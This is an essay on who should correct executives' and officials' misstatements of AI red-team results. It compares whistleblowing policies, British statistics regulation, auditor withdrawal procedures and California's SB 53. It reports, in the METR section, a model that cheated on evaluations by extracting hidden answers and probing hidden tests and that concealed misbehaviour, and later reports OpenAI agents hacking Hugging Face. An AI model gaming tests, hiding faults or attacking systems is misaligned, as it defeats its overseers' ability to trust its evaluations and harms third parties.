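In its 2026 index, the institute scored the companies from 0 to 10 on many features of their policies, using published documents and the companies' survey answers. Three of these features matter most here.

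| Company | Protects reports of deliberately deceiving the public | Protects going public if other channels fail or danger is imminent | Separate channel for complaints about top executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Google | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On paper, Anthropic firmly protects a researcher who reports a deception internally but does not protect her if she then tells the public. OpenAI scores lowest on deception. When the institute asked which concerns its policy explicitly covered, OpenAI did not select misleading communications about AI capabilities. Google's perfect scores depend on what the company said about documents that outsiders cannot read. The deception column is also about intentional deception, so even a 10 does not guarantee that a policy covers a chief executive who misstates findings through carelessness.

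OpenAI's 10 for complaints about executives is also doubtful. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds no explicit commitment to a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders, no right of appeal, and no direct way for a dissatisfied employee to take her case to the board's safety committee. De George's requirement to exhaust the internal channels would then be hard to satisfy, since an employee may never learn whether the board heard her.

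### Reasons for starting inside

Most mistakes are easy to fix early, and a chief executive who misread a summary may be glad to hear about it before a journalist does. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal for more openness about internal channels, argues that a company whose channels fail loses its chance to deal with problems early.

The red-teamer may also be the one who is wrong. Suppose engineers repaired the safeguards after her test, and a second team then made 200 attempts without success. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but "found no way" would accurately describe the later test. A manager could explain this to her in five minutes. If she had already gone to the press, she would have made a public misstatement of her own, and people would be less willing to listen to the next researcher who contradicted an executive.

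Starting with an internal correction also protects information that should stay secret. Attackers can learn from even a bare "14 of 200" that the safeguards can fail, and a researcher who answers a reporter's follow-up questions may reveal how. An internal correction lets the company fix the weakness first.

Supporters of the cautious view also say that a researcher who stays on good terms with the company keeps her access to its models, and so has a chance of catching the next problem. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which staff at a technology company speak out, and the company then breaks up their team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. This is a journalist's generalisation from a few cases at Meta, Google and OpenAI, but a red-teamer could reasonably worry about it.

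Complaining internally is not safe either. AIWI reported that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported inside their companies. That share is high partly because most whistleblowers start there, including 75% of those in the regulator's successful cases in 2021. If both figures described the same group, those who began internally would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. This ratio is only suggestive, since the figures describe different groups and people who go straight to a regulator may escape retaliation simply because their employers never find out who they are. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the internal route is the safe one.

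Recent events at OpenAI support the same conclusion, though the facts are disputed. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) reported that one of them had been a contact for an outside evaluator, and that another said the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The three deny going beyond their jobs. Koch leads AIWI and advocates for whistleblowers, so this is one side's interpretation. If the researchers are right, they lost their access even for contacts that were part of their work.

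The arguments from easy correction and from secrecy are therefore stronger than the argument from access. They justify giving the company a chance to respond, but not waiting for long.

### How long the company should have

The main objection to the cautious view is that a false public statement does harm while the researcher is still trying to get it corrected internally. Ford could have made the Pinto safer without telling anyone what its engineers had found, but a company has to correct a false public statement publicly. If the chief executive privately admits his mistake and promises to be more careful, everyone who heard the interview still believes that testing found no way to get dangerous help. The red-teamer's internal efforts have worked only if the company issues a public correction, which at least is easy for her to check.

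Suppose the number of new people who come across the interview each day halves every three days. About 37% of its eventual audience would have seen it after two days, 80% after a week and 99.9% after 30 days. If a company took the 30 days OpenAI allows itself for an update on a misconduct report, almost everyone who would ever hear the false claim would have heard it before the company answered the red-teamer.

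But much of the harm comes later, when people act on what they heard. If a hospital takes four months to choose a model, it can still use a correction that reaches the right people in the second month, but a correction on Friday is too late for a legislator who voted on Thursday. This suggests setting a deadline at the end of a short fixed period or at the next important decision that relies on the claim, whichever comes first.

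The fixed period could be about a week. Comparing one sentence with one test result should take the company no more than two working days, and it then needs a few more to agree on a correction and publish it. If the exact figure would help attackers exploit a weakness that engineers have not yet repaired, the company can withdraw the claim immediately and publish the figure later. A dispute about whether the test was sound would take longer, but in that case the chief executive may not have misstated anything.

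An employee who treats going public as a last resort can still do it first if the other steps are plainly useless or too slow, and in some cases even a week is too long. In an appendix for staff in the European Union, OpenAI notes that the law there may protect public disclosure without earlier steps when an employee reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent, or that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation.

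The engineers' ethics board also wanted a time limit in the case of the building, but a red-teamer who sets her own deadline may appear to be threatening her employer. It would be better for the company to set the deadline in its reporting policy. The company would promise to publish either a correction or its reasons for refusing by then, and to let the researcher quote the finding if it does neither. OpenAI's policy contains no such promise. Until a company makes one, the researcher has to decide for herself how long to wait, and she may have to defend that decision to the company.

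## The view that correction is the institution's duty

A red-teamer who follows the cautious view has to judge how serious a misstatement is, decide whom to tell and set her employer a deadline, and she may lose her job if she judges badly. On the institutional view, none of this should fall to her, because correcting the record is an organisation's job. British official statistics and American auditing already work roughly this way.

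### Why the duty might not be hers

A company employs some people to test models and others to speak for it. Richard De George, whose five criteria belong to the cautious view, defended a similar division of labour in a 1981 article on the Pinto. He argued that engineers must do their jobs well and report what they see to management, but need not insist that management accept their standards, because nobody pays them or expects them to do so. By this reasoning, the red-teamer has done her part once she has reported the 14 successes to her managers. Courts have sometimes accepted such a division, as an Italian appeal court did for the scientists who advised officials before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

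In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles that scientific advisers can choose from. A pure scientist publishes results and leaves their use to others, while a science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out the range of available policies, which Pielke thought committees usually did better than individuals. He regarded all four roles as legitimate, so a red-teamer who chose to be a pure scientist would have no duty to correct accounts of her results in the press. But Pielke worried mainly about scientists who promote a policy while claiming only to report facts. Stating that 14 attempts succeeded promotes no policy, so his scheme gives her little reason to stay silent.

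A single tester also sees only part of the evidence. Suppose four other teams each made 200 similar attempts on the same model and none succeeded. The overall success rate would be 14 in 1,000, or 1.4%, a fifth of the rate the red-teamer would report. Only someone with all five sets of results could give the public the right number. "Found no way" would still be false, because a single success refutes it. Her partial view is therefore a much better reason to stay silent about a vague claim, such as "attacks rarely work", than about a flat denial.

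She has also promised confidentiality, so she needs the company's permission to publish the figure, whereas the company can release it whenever it likes. Defenders of the institutional view conclude that the duty should fall on the party that can carry it out without breaking a promise. This seems right, but her promise to keep the figure secret does not oblige her to help deceive people, and it would not excuse her for repeating "found no way" at a conference.

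Some writers also think that she owes the company loyalty. In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Sissela Bok compared the whistleblower to someone who is "neither referee nor coach" but stops the game by blowing the whistle on her own team. Bok thought that whistleblowing was sometimes justified, but her comparison suggests why an institution needs someone whose job is to step in. The business ethicist Ronald Duska argued that companies are not proper objects of loyalty because they deal with their staff for profit. His argument is persuasive about the company, but less so about the red-teamer's five colleagues, whose work may suffer because of what she says.

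The strongest argument is that a duty to correct publicly would demand too much of individual researchers. In his 1958 essay *Saints and Heroes*, the philosopher J. O. Urmson described a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. Nobody could have ordered him to do so or blamed him for holding back. Urmson thought a moral code should demand only what ordinary people can manage, partly because people stop complying with a code that demands too much. In 2010, Wim Vandekerckhove and Eva Tsahuridu made a narrower argument about whistleblowing, accepting that a moral duty to blow the whistle might be defensible but arguing that legislators could not feasibly make it a legal one.

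On Urmson's argument, a correction that would end the red-teamer's career is admirable rather than obligatory. That argument does not excuse a well-known professor who tested the model on a short contract and could correct the claim in an afternoon by quoting the published system card. To excuse her as well, defenders have to rely on the division of roles, which is a weaker argument when the person responsible for speaking has just said something false.

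### A regulator that corrects ministers

The UK Statistics Authority oversees Britain's official statistics. It is independent of government and reports to the country's parliaments and the Northern Ireland Assembly, not to a minister. Under section 8 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*, it must monitor official statistics, may report concerns to whoever is responsible for the statistics and may publish what it finds. The section does not give it the power to make a minister retract anything.

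The Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, does most of this work. Anyone can email it a concern. The office says its staff aim to acknowledge the email within one working day, check whether the case is in scope and how urgent it is, and usually speak to the statisticians or the politician's office before reaching a judgement. Under the office's *Our Interventions Policy*, it decides whether to publish based on the value of doing so and how likely the public is to be misled about something important. It keeps the names of individuals who raise concerns confidential. The Authority's chair replies if a member of parliament complains or the issue concerns wider political use of a figure.

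Most of the Office for Statistics Regulation's interventions are private. Its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) counts 167 cases, which took a median of 22 days to close. Its *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026) records 111 private responses and 19 public ones, with no response to 34 enquiries and three cases still open. About 40% of cases concerned the use or misuse of statistics. The office found a quarter of all cases through its own monitoring, so it does not depend entirely on others to report problems.

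Its best-known dispute concerned a slogan from the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week. Andrew Dilnot, then the Authority's chair, pointed out two months before the vote that Britain never sent that much, because a rebate came off first. In September 2017 Boris Johnson, by then foreign secretary, wrote in a newspaper that Britain would "take back control" of roughly £350 million a week and that much of it could go to the health service. Norgrove (2017), Dilnot's successor, told Johnson in a public letter that he was confusing gross and net contributions, and called this "a clear misuse of official statistics".

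Johnson stood by his claim, replying that he had written about control of the money, not extra money to spend, and that Norgrove could have raised the matter privately. Full Fact's *The Foreign Secretary and the UK Statistics Authority* (2017), an independent check of both letters, found Johnson's claim wrong. Four months later he called the figure a "gross underestimate" (BBC News, *£350m Brexit claim was 'too low', says Boris Johnson*). But he also accepted that only about half of the gross contribution might be available for public services, as Norgrove (2018) pointed out in reply to a question from the Labour MP Keir Starmer. Nobody can tell whether the Authority's letter influenced that concession.

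In 2026 the Authority corrected Starmer himself. As prime minister, he had told MPs in March that the government would spend £270 billion more on defence over the parliament than it otherwise would have. On 29 May the Wales Office, a government department, posted that the government had delivered a £270 billion "increase". The figure was the total planned spending, as James Cartlidge, the opposition's defence spokesman, pointed out in a complaint on 3 June. Young (2026), the Authority's interim chair, replied to Cartlidge on 5 August and, according to Markson (2026) in *Stats watchdog*, agreed that the claims were "incorrect and misleading".

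The Wales Office changed its post two days after the complaint. The Office for Statistics Regulation also found that a Ministry of Defence spokesman had made the same claim to journalists. The Wales Office reviewed how it checks press statements, and the ministry's statisticians spoke to its press officers about the wording. These changes are useful, but the Authority took nine weeks to correct the claims publicly, and its letter mentions no correction by Starmer.

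In February 2026 the Welsh Government announced that it had met its target of 100,000 apprenticeships. Total starts had passed 100,000, but a stricter count, which leaves out people who withdraw in the first eight weeks, had not. The UK Statistics Authority challenged the claim, and the Welsh Government answered that both counts were robust. In *Penny Young to Julie James MS*, Young accepted that both had their uses but urged ministers to say which one they were using and why. A junior statistician would have found it hard to keep up that argument with her own ministers.

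The Authority often has to rely on embarrassment, which does not work on everyone. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the professional body for British statisticians, wants stricter rules for ministers. In its *Post-election briefing* (2024), the RSS complained that some ministers had repeated misleading claims even after the Authority cautioned them. The public still gets a correction in such cases, and the statisticians who compiled the figures do not have to sign it.

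### What government statisticians must do

Under practice 1.4 of the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), the teams that produce official statistics must themselves monitor how people use them and either "challenge notable misuse" or raise their concerns with the regulator. They must also advise on the use of statistics in ministers' statements and clarify what a figure means when someone uses it inappropriately.

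A team can therefore meet practice 1.4 by contacting the regulator without speaking to the press. The duty to clarify may call for a public note, but that duty also falls on the producers collectively, so a junior analyst does not have to publish one under her own name. This puts the institutional view into practice, but adds that the people who know the figures must not simply ignore the misuse.

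A separate part of the Code covers everyone who communicates for a public body, including ministers. It says they should follow their analysts' advice, and if they refer to unpublished figures, the body should publish those figures as soon as possible, ideally the same day. Organisations outside government can adopt the Code's principles voluntarily. An AI company that also adopted the rule on unpublished figures would have to release the red team's results soon after its chief executive cited them, and readers could then see that 14 attempts had succeeded.

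The regulator might already be able to respond to some misstatements about AI. Its policy lets it advise on figures other than official statistics, including unpublished operational information and statistics in government-commissioned research. The minister who said that government tests had "certified" a model gave no figure, so the regulator would probably not respond to that remark. The regulator would have a better reason to respond if he had said that the model resisted every attack.

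### How an auditor withdraws a report

An auditor checks a company's accounts and signs a report that investors and lenders rely on. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its *AS 2905* applies when an auditor learns, after signing, of facts that already existed at the time and might have changed the report.

He must first find out whether the information is reliable, and discuss it with the client at whatever level is appropriate, including the board. He must act if it would have affected his report and if he believes that people who are relying on the accounts, or are likely to, would think it important. The procedure then runs as follows:

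1. He advises the client to tell those people, usually by issuing revised accounts. If working out the effect will take a long investigation, the client should meanwhile warn them not to rely on the old accounts.
2. He satisfies himself that the client has done this.
3. If the client refuses, he notifies every member of the board of the refusal and warns them that he will act himself.
4. Unless his lawyer recommends a different course, he tells the client that it must no longer associate his report with the accounts.
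5. He tells the regulators with authority over the client that nobody should rely on his report any longer.
6. He tells each person he knows to be relying on it. Since he can't usually write to every shareholder, he asks a regulator to take whatever steps are needed to inform them.

The auditor's disclosure must be precise and factual, go no further than necessary and avoid commenting on anyone's conduct or motives. If the client has blocked his investigation, he need not give the details. He can say that information has reached him, that the client has not helped him check it, and that if it is true nobody should rely on his report. He may do this only if he believes the accounts are likely to be misleading.

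This last notice is a withdrawal of association, and is more useful than most because it goes to a regulator and to the people known to be relying on the report. As in the cautious view, internal steps come before external ones. But the auditor's role already includes these steps, so he does not have to invent a procedure or justify having one. A trainee who notices the problem can take it to the partner in charge of the audit.

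The auditor withdraws a report that turned out to be unreliable, whereas the red team's report was right and the chief executive misdescribed it. If the red team told the public to stop relying on its report, it would be disowning the only accurate account of the tests. An AI version of the procedure would instead need a warning not to rely on the company's description. The auditor's procedure would fit better if an evaluator had reported no successes and later discovered that its test was broken, while the company went on quoting the result.

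### What AI would need

Any body that corrected AI companies and ministers would have to be independent of both. Even the Statistics Authority's independence has limits. BBC News' *Stats boss quits as minister says new leadership needed* reported that a Cabinet Office minister called new leadership "critical" when he announced the resignation of the Authority's chair. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the Authority's board for failing to act on problems at the national statistics office, according to UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026). The dispute was about poor data rather than a letter to a minister, and the criticism may well have been fair. But a chair who might have to contradict the government needs protection from being removed for doing so. Auditors' independence is limited in a different way, because their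 clients pay them.

The new body would also need access to the test results. The Statistics Authority can often compare a politician's words with figures that anyone can download. The new body would have to read unpublished tests, including those that companies run on their own models, and compare different versions of a model. If a company refused access, the body could do as auditors do and announce that it had been unable to check the claim. The public would then at least know not to take the claim on trust.

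Access to results is of limited use to a body that cannot speak about them. The Statistics Authority has a legal power to publish its findings, but some AI evaluators work under terms that let the developer review or block what they publish. Parliament or Congress could give a new body the right to publish. Until then, developers could accept contracts that include the pollsters' exception for serious distortions.

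Finally, an AI corrector would need a defined trigger so that others could tell when it had failed to act. An auditor's duty is triggered when an error matters and people are relying on the report. Reliance is hard to prove, but from 15 December 2026 a related audit standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, generally treats a report's inclusion in a company's latest required filing as evidence that people rely on it. An AI corrector could similarly presume that people rely on a safety claim while the model is on sale. It would then have to act whenever a company or official made a safety claim that the test results did not support and refused to correct it.

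It would also have to be quick. If an interview's daily new audience halves every three days, the statistics regulator's median of 22 days would be far too slow. Many of the regulator's cases are more complicated than a dispute about one test, so a specialist body should be able to do it in a week.

### Until such a body exists

No body with all these powers covers AI companies. Critics of the institutional view say that the duty must therefore fall to individuals. If a beach has no lifeguard, a strong swimmer who sees someone drowning cannot walk away on the grounds that rescue is a lifeguard's job. If the company has refused to correct "found no way", and no regulator can force it to, six red-teamers may be the only people who can tell the public.

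Defenders can reply by drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued in his 1988 article *Mediating Duties* that institutions exist partly to spread burdens that individuals could not reasonably carry alone, and that people have a duty to help create an institution where one is missing. On this account, the red-teamer has a duty to act, but not to sacrifice her career. She should object in writing to her managers, refuse to repeat the claim or let the company use her name to support it, and press for a contract that allows corrections. The companies and governments that could have set up an institution to correct such claims are much more to blame for its absence than she is.

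This reply works against a demand for heroism, but it fails when a correction would be easy and safe to make or would prevent a grave harm, just as the swimmer has no excuse if there is a rope at his feet. Suppose a hospital is about to buy the model because of the interview, and the professor on the short contract could stop the purchase by sending its managers a page of the published system card. She should send it, even if someone else should have done so first.

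For most red-teamers, the closest substitute for a regulator is an evaluator organisation. It can write the auditor's sequence into its next contract: ask the developer for a correction, notify the board if the developer refuses, and then warn regulators and the public under its own name. The developer would have to agree to those terms, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for access may not feel able to insist. If several evaluators insisted together, a developer would find it harder to choose the most compliant one.

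## Telling a false statement from a fair reading of the results

Whoever corrects a chief executive, whether the red-teamer, her company or a regulator, must first be sure that he said something wrong. A claim such as "found no way" is easy to judge, but executives and officials usually speak more loosely, and much of what they say about tests is partly true.

### Other ways to describe 14 successes

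The 14 successes flatly contradict the chief executive's actual claim.

The chief executive might instead have said that the safeguards "hold more than nine times in ten". This is true of the test, where they held in 186 of 200 attempts, or 93%. As a claim about the safeguards in general, it goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the true rate could be as low as about 89%. If the safeguards really held exactly nine times in ten, the red team would still have had about a 9% chance of getting 14 successes or fewer. Had the safeguards held at the same 93% rate over 400 attempts, the whole range of plausible rates would have been above 90%, though only just. He is probably right, and a red-teamer who publicly called him wrong would be overstating the evidence, but she could fairly ask him to add "in our tests".

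The same sentence could still mislead people, because it describes single attempts and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some requests may never work. But a listener who concluded that nine in ten attackers would fail could be badly mistaken, even though the chief executive never said that.

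If he had called the safeguards "robust", nobody could test the claim unless the company had defined the word, because he would not have said what failure rate he had in mind. Suppose the company's system card calls a safeguard robust when fewer than 1% of expert attacks succeed. The red team's result would then contradict him, since even the bottom of its interval is about 4%. Without a definition, the most she can usefully do is ask the company for one. Unfortunately, this means an executive who has been corrected once may learn to say "robust" every time.

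He might also have said, "In testing, the model refused 186 dangerous requests." That is true, but most listeners would assume that it refused all of them. How misleading this is depends on the question. If the interviewer had asked whether anyone got past the safeguards, the answer would amount to a no. Under the American pollsters' code, AAPOR members also pledge that any findings they report will be a "balanced and accurate portrayal" of the results. A simple way to check whether an omission is misleading is to restore the missing fact and see if the impression changes. "The model refused 186 dangerous requests and answered 14" is no longer reassuring, whereas adding the confidence interval to "93%" would change few people's minds.

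### When the testers have three answers

The testers in the invented case agree on the count, but METR got three very different estimates of the same quantity when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

That quantity was the model's 50% time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A time horizon of 11 hours means the model would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. It does not mean the model works for 11 hours, or that anyone could rely on it to finish such a task.

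GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it planted code in its interim submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The interval therefore ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

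Each method is defensible. An employer who wants working software has no use for a model that copies the answer. But someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might reasonably think that finding the hidden code showed skill.

The table grades some sentences that an executive or official might have said about this evaluation.

| Public sentence | Grade | Reason |
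|---|---|---|
| "METR could not measure the time horizon reliably." | Fair | This was METR's own conclusion. |
| "METR put the time horizon at about 11 hours." | Misleading | The figure is real, but METR did not consider it robust. |
| "METR found that the model can work alone for 270 hours." | False | The figure counts cheating as success, and it describes the length of tasks for people. |
| "The model cheats more than any other AI." | Overstated | METR compared it only with public models that it had tested in a particular setup. |
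| "METR doesn't think the model could fully automate AI research." | Fair | METR did say this, relying on other test scores and the long-term trend. |
| "METR found the model's behaviour reassuring." | False | METR was reassured about OpenAI's monitoring. |

The last sentence is the easiest mistake to make in good faith, because METR did use the word "reassuring". It had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told it about similar incidents inside the company. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably catch worse ones. It added that it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to hide them. METR found it reassuring that the faults had been caught, so a minister who shortened this to "reassuring behaviour" would be wrongly praising the model.

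The sentence about 11 hours is the hardest to judge. An executive who said "about 11 hours by METR's standard method, though METR doesn't trust the figure" would have said nothing wrong. Leaving out the caveat matters little in a podcast but could matter a great deal to a legislator writing a time limit into a bill.

### Two tests already in writing

The allowance for honest disagreement in AAPOR's rules for pollsters would cover two METR researchers who differed over whether 11 hours or 71 was the better estimate. But AAPOR says only that differences of opinion are "not necessarily" distortions, so a client cannot escape correction just by calling his claim an interpretation. It leaves the handling of such differences to the pollster's professional judgement. A pollster has to correct errors in her own work only if they could influence how people interpret the results. The rule about other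 people's distortions has no such limit, so read literally, it might require her to correct a client's trivial mistake.

California set a narrower test in SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, they may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

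Lawyers generally call a falsehood material if it could affect a reasonable person's decision, so that test would not require corrections of trivial slips. Catastrophic risk is a much tighter limit. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, it means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. "Found no way" could therefore break the law if the 14 answers were steps towards a nerve agent, but not if they explained how to pick a lock. The law would not cover the minister's remark, because the ban applies only to developers.

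Legislators added the good-faith exception late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists it among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Despite its name, the exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as honest. A chief executive who sincerely trusted a bad summary acted in good faith, but he may not have acted reasonably if one phone call to the red team would have shown him the error.

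An exception like this makes sense in a law that punishes people, but not in a test for when the public needs a correction, because listeners who believe "found no way" are just as wrong if the chief executive was sincere. A researcher deciding whether a correction is due should therefore use the words "materially false or misleading" without the exception. The chief executive's sincerity should affect what she says about him, and it is a good reason to tell him privately first. Once she has shown him the 14 successes, he would find it very hard to repeat the claim in good faith.

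### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and within weeks OpenAI and its critics were arguing over what the company's framework meant. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

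OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more careful. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three cybersecurity evaluations, but the company considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. Altman's sentence was therefore stronger than the finding. But its error was to exaggerate the danger, not to downplay it, and anyone could check it against the card, so few people would say a researcher had a duty to correct it.

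The more serious argument was about safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. The group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop a High model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the critics had misread it. According to OpenAI, the safeguards were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods, which this model had not shown.

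Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and said they did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already scored highest in the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

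A tester inside OpenAI who agreed with the Midas Project could have objected to two of the company's statements. The first, that it was complying with the law, depended on how to read a policy, and her access to the test results would have given her no special authority on that question. The second was that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. If she had run those tests and seen the opposite, she would have known something no outside critic could know. There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI was in that position.

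The allegation does not appear to have led to any ruling or penalty. The California Attorney General's office, which enforces the law, would not say at the time whether it was investigating. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the models behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. He thought the models had probably reached Critical, the framework's higher danger level, but accepted that the framework's wording was open to dispute. The attack involved later models, so it cannot show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

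In September the Midas Project made an allegation that was much easier to check. OpenAI had promised in a new framework in May to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the next three major releases. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that the new framework explained how its existing practices met legal requirements. Whether the omission broke the law is debatable, but if an executive had said that the company published the tiers, anyone could have shown the statement was false by reading the system cards.

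California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about how securely it tested its models. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations. SB 53 did not cover the attack itself, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, has called that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The suit may eventually test what companies can say about their safeguards, but it is unlikely to settle what OpenAI's framework meant in February.

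### The risks of correcting too much

A researcher who corrected every doubtful claim would often be wrong herself. Suppose executives make 100 public claims about test results, and 10 are false in ways that matter. If she catches 9 of those but also objects to 18 of the 90 fair claims, two-thirds of her corrections are wrong, and the public would be right to ignore her. A colleague with a stricter standard for objecting catches only 7 false claims but objects to just 2 fair ones, so 7 of her 9 corrections are right. She misses two more false claims, but the public has reason to believe her corrections.

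Even a researcher with the right data may have counted it in a way that others would dispute. Someone on the red team judged 14 of the model's answers dangerous. If a second expert thought that only 5 would help anyone, the success rate would fall from 7% to 2.5%, and an executive who said that attacks "rarely work" would have a reasonable defence. But "found no way" would still be false. Similarly, a tester who had seen only the METR figure that counted cheating as success might wrongly correct an executive who said 11 hours.

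A dispute about methods is also hard for outsiders to follow. METR could judge that a model was not far ahead of its rivals even though estimates of its time horizon were 11, 71 and over 270 hours. But if three honest experts each gave a hospital's managers one of those figures, the managers might wrongly conclude that nobody knew anything.

Subtle errors also take more detail to correct. The red-teamer can refute "found no way" just by saying that some attempts succeeded. To explain why "nine times in ten" might mislead people, she would have to discuss success rates, repeated attempts and perhaps which kinds of request worked, and those details could help an attacker. SB 53 lets a developer remove details from its published safety documents to protect public safety or cybersecurity, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. The developer must describe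 what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A researcher could correct a claim in the same way, by saying that she is withholding the method and keeping a record that an investigator could check.

### Claims clear enough to support a duty

These risks are smallest when two competent people with access to all the results would both reject the sentence. If such people could reasonably disagree about it, a researcher may still join the argument, but it is hard to say that she must. Four kinds of claim usually pass this test:

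- A flat denial that a result refutes, such as "found no way".
- A wrong account of what a test measured or how it came out, such as turning a time horizon into hours of unaided work.
- A conclusion that the speaker attributes to testers who did not reach it, such as METR's supposed approval of the model's behaviour.
- A true statement that leaves out a fact which would reverse the answer to the question asked, such as "refused 186 dangerous requests" in reply to a question about whether anyone got through.

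The error must also be material. A chief executive who says a test included 210 attempts when it included 200 has misstated the test, but nobody would choose a different model because of that error.

Claims that rest on words like "robust", a choice between defensible methods, or a disputed reading of a company's policy do not count as false statements. Neither do predictions, such as a claim that the next model will be safe, because no existing result can refute them. A researcher can still press the company to define its terms or publish its method, and if it refuses, outsiders have a reason to distrust the claim.

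The minister's claim that government tests "certified" the model as safe can be checked against the record, even if people never agree on whether the model is safe. The UK's institute, for example, said from the start that it would not issue such certificates. If the minister's institute doesn't issue them either, he has attributed to its staff a conclusion they never reached. They could correct him without revealing any test results.

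## Does silence make a scientist responsible? L'Aquila and Hurricane Dorian

A red-teamer who knows that "found no way" is false and says nothing has not lied, but she may wonder whether she shares the blame with the chief executive if a hospital buys the model because of the interview and a patient is harmed. Before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, an official falsely reassured the public and attributed the reassurance to scientists. Italian courts then spent four years on a similar question. In 2019 American weather forecasters contradicted their president within twenty minutes of his claim about Hurricane Dorian, and an inquiry later faulted their agency's leaders for rebuking them.

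### The week before the earthquake

L'Aquila is a city in the mountains of central Italy, where an earthquake in 1703 killed about 6,000 people. In October 2008 a swarm of mostly small tremors began nearby and continued for months. *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) describes how residents grew more anxious as the shocks became stronger and more frequent. Alexander, who studies disasters, knew all seven men whom prosecutors later charged. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, added to the alarm. He measured radon, a gas that cracking rock can release, and on 29 March 2009 he warned the authorities that a strong earthquake might strike within a week, probably near a town 70 km away, but the warning leaked to the public.

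A magnitude 4.1 tremor followed on 30 March, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, the government's panel of expert advisers, for the next day. The meeting's stated purpose, in the letter convening it, was an objective evaluation of the tremors. But Alexander reports that the participants admitted the main purpose was to discuss how to reassure people.

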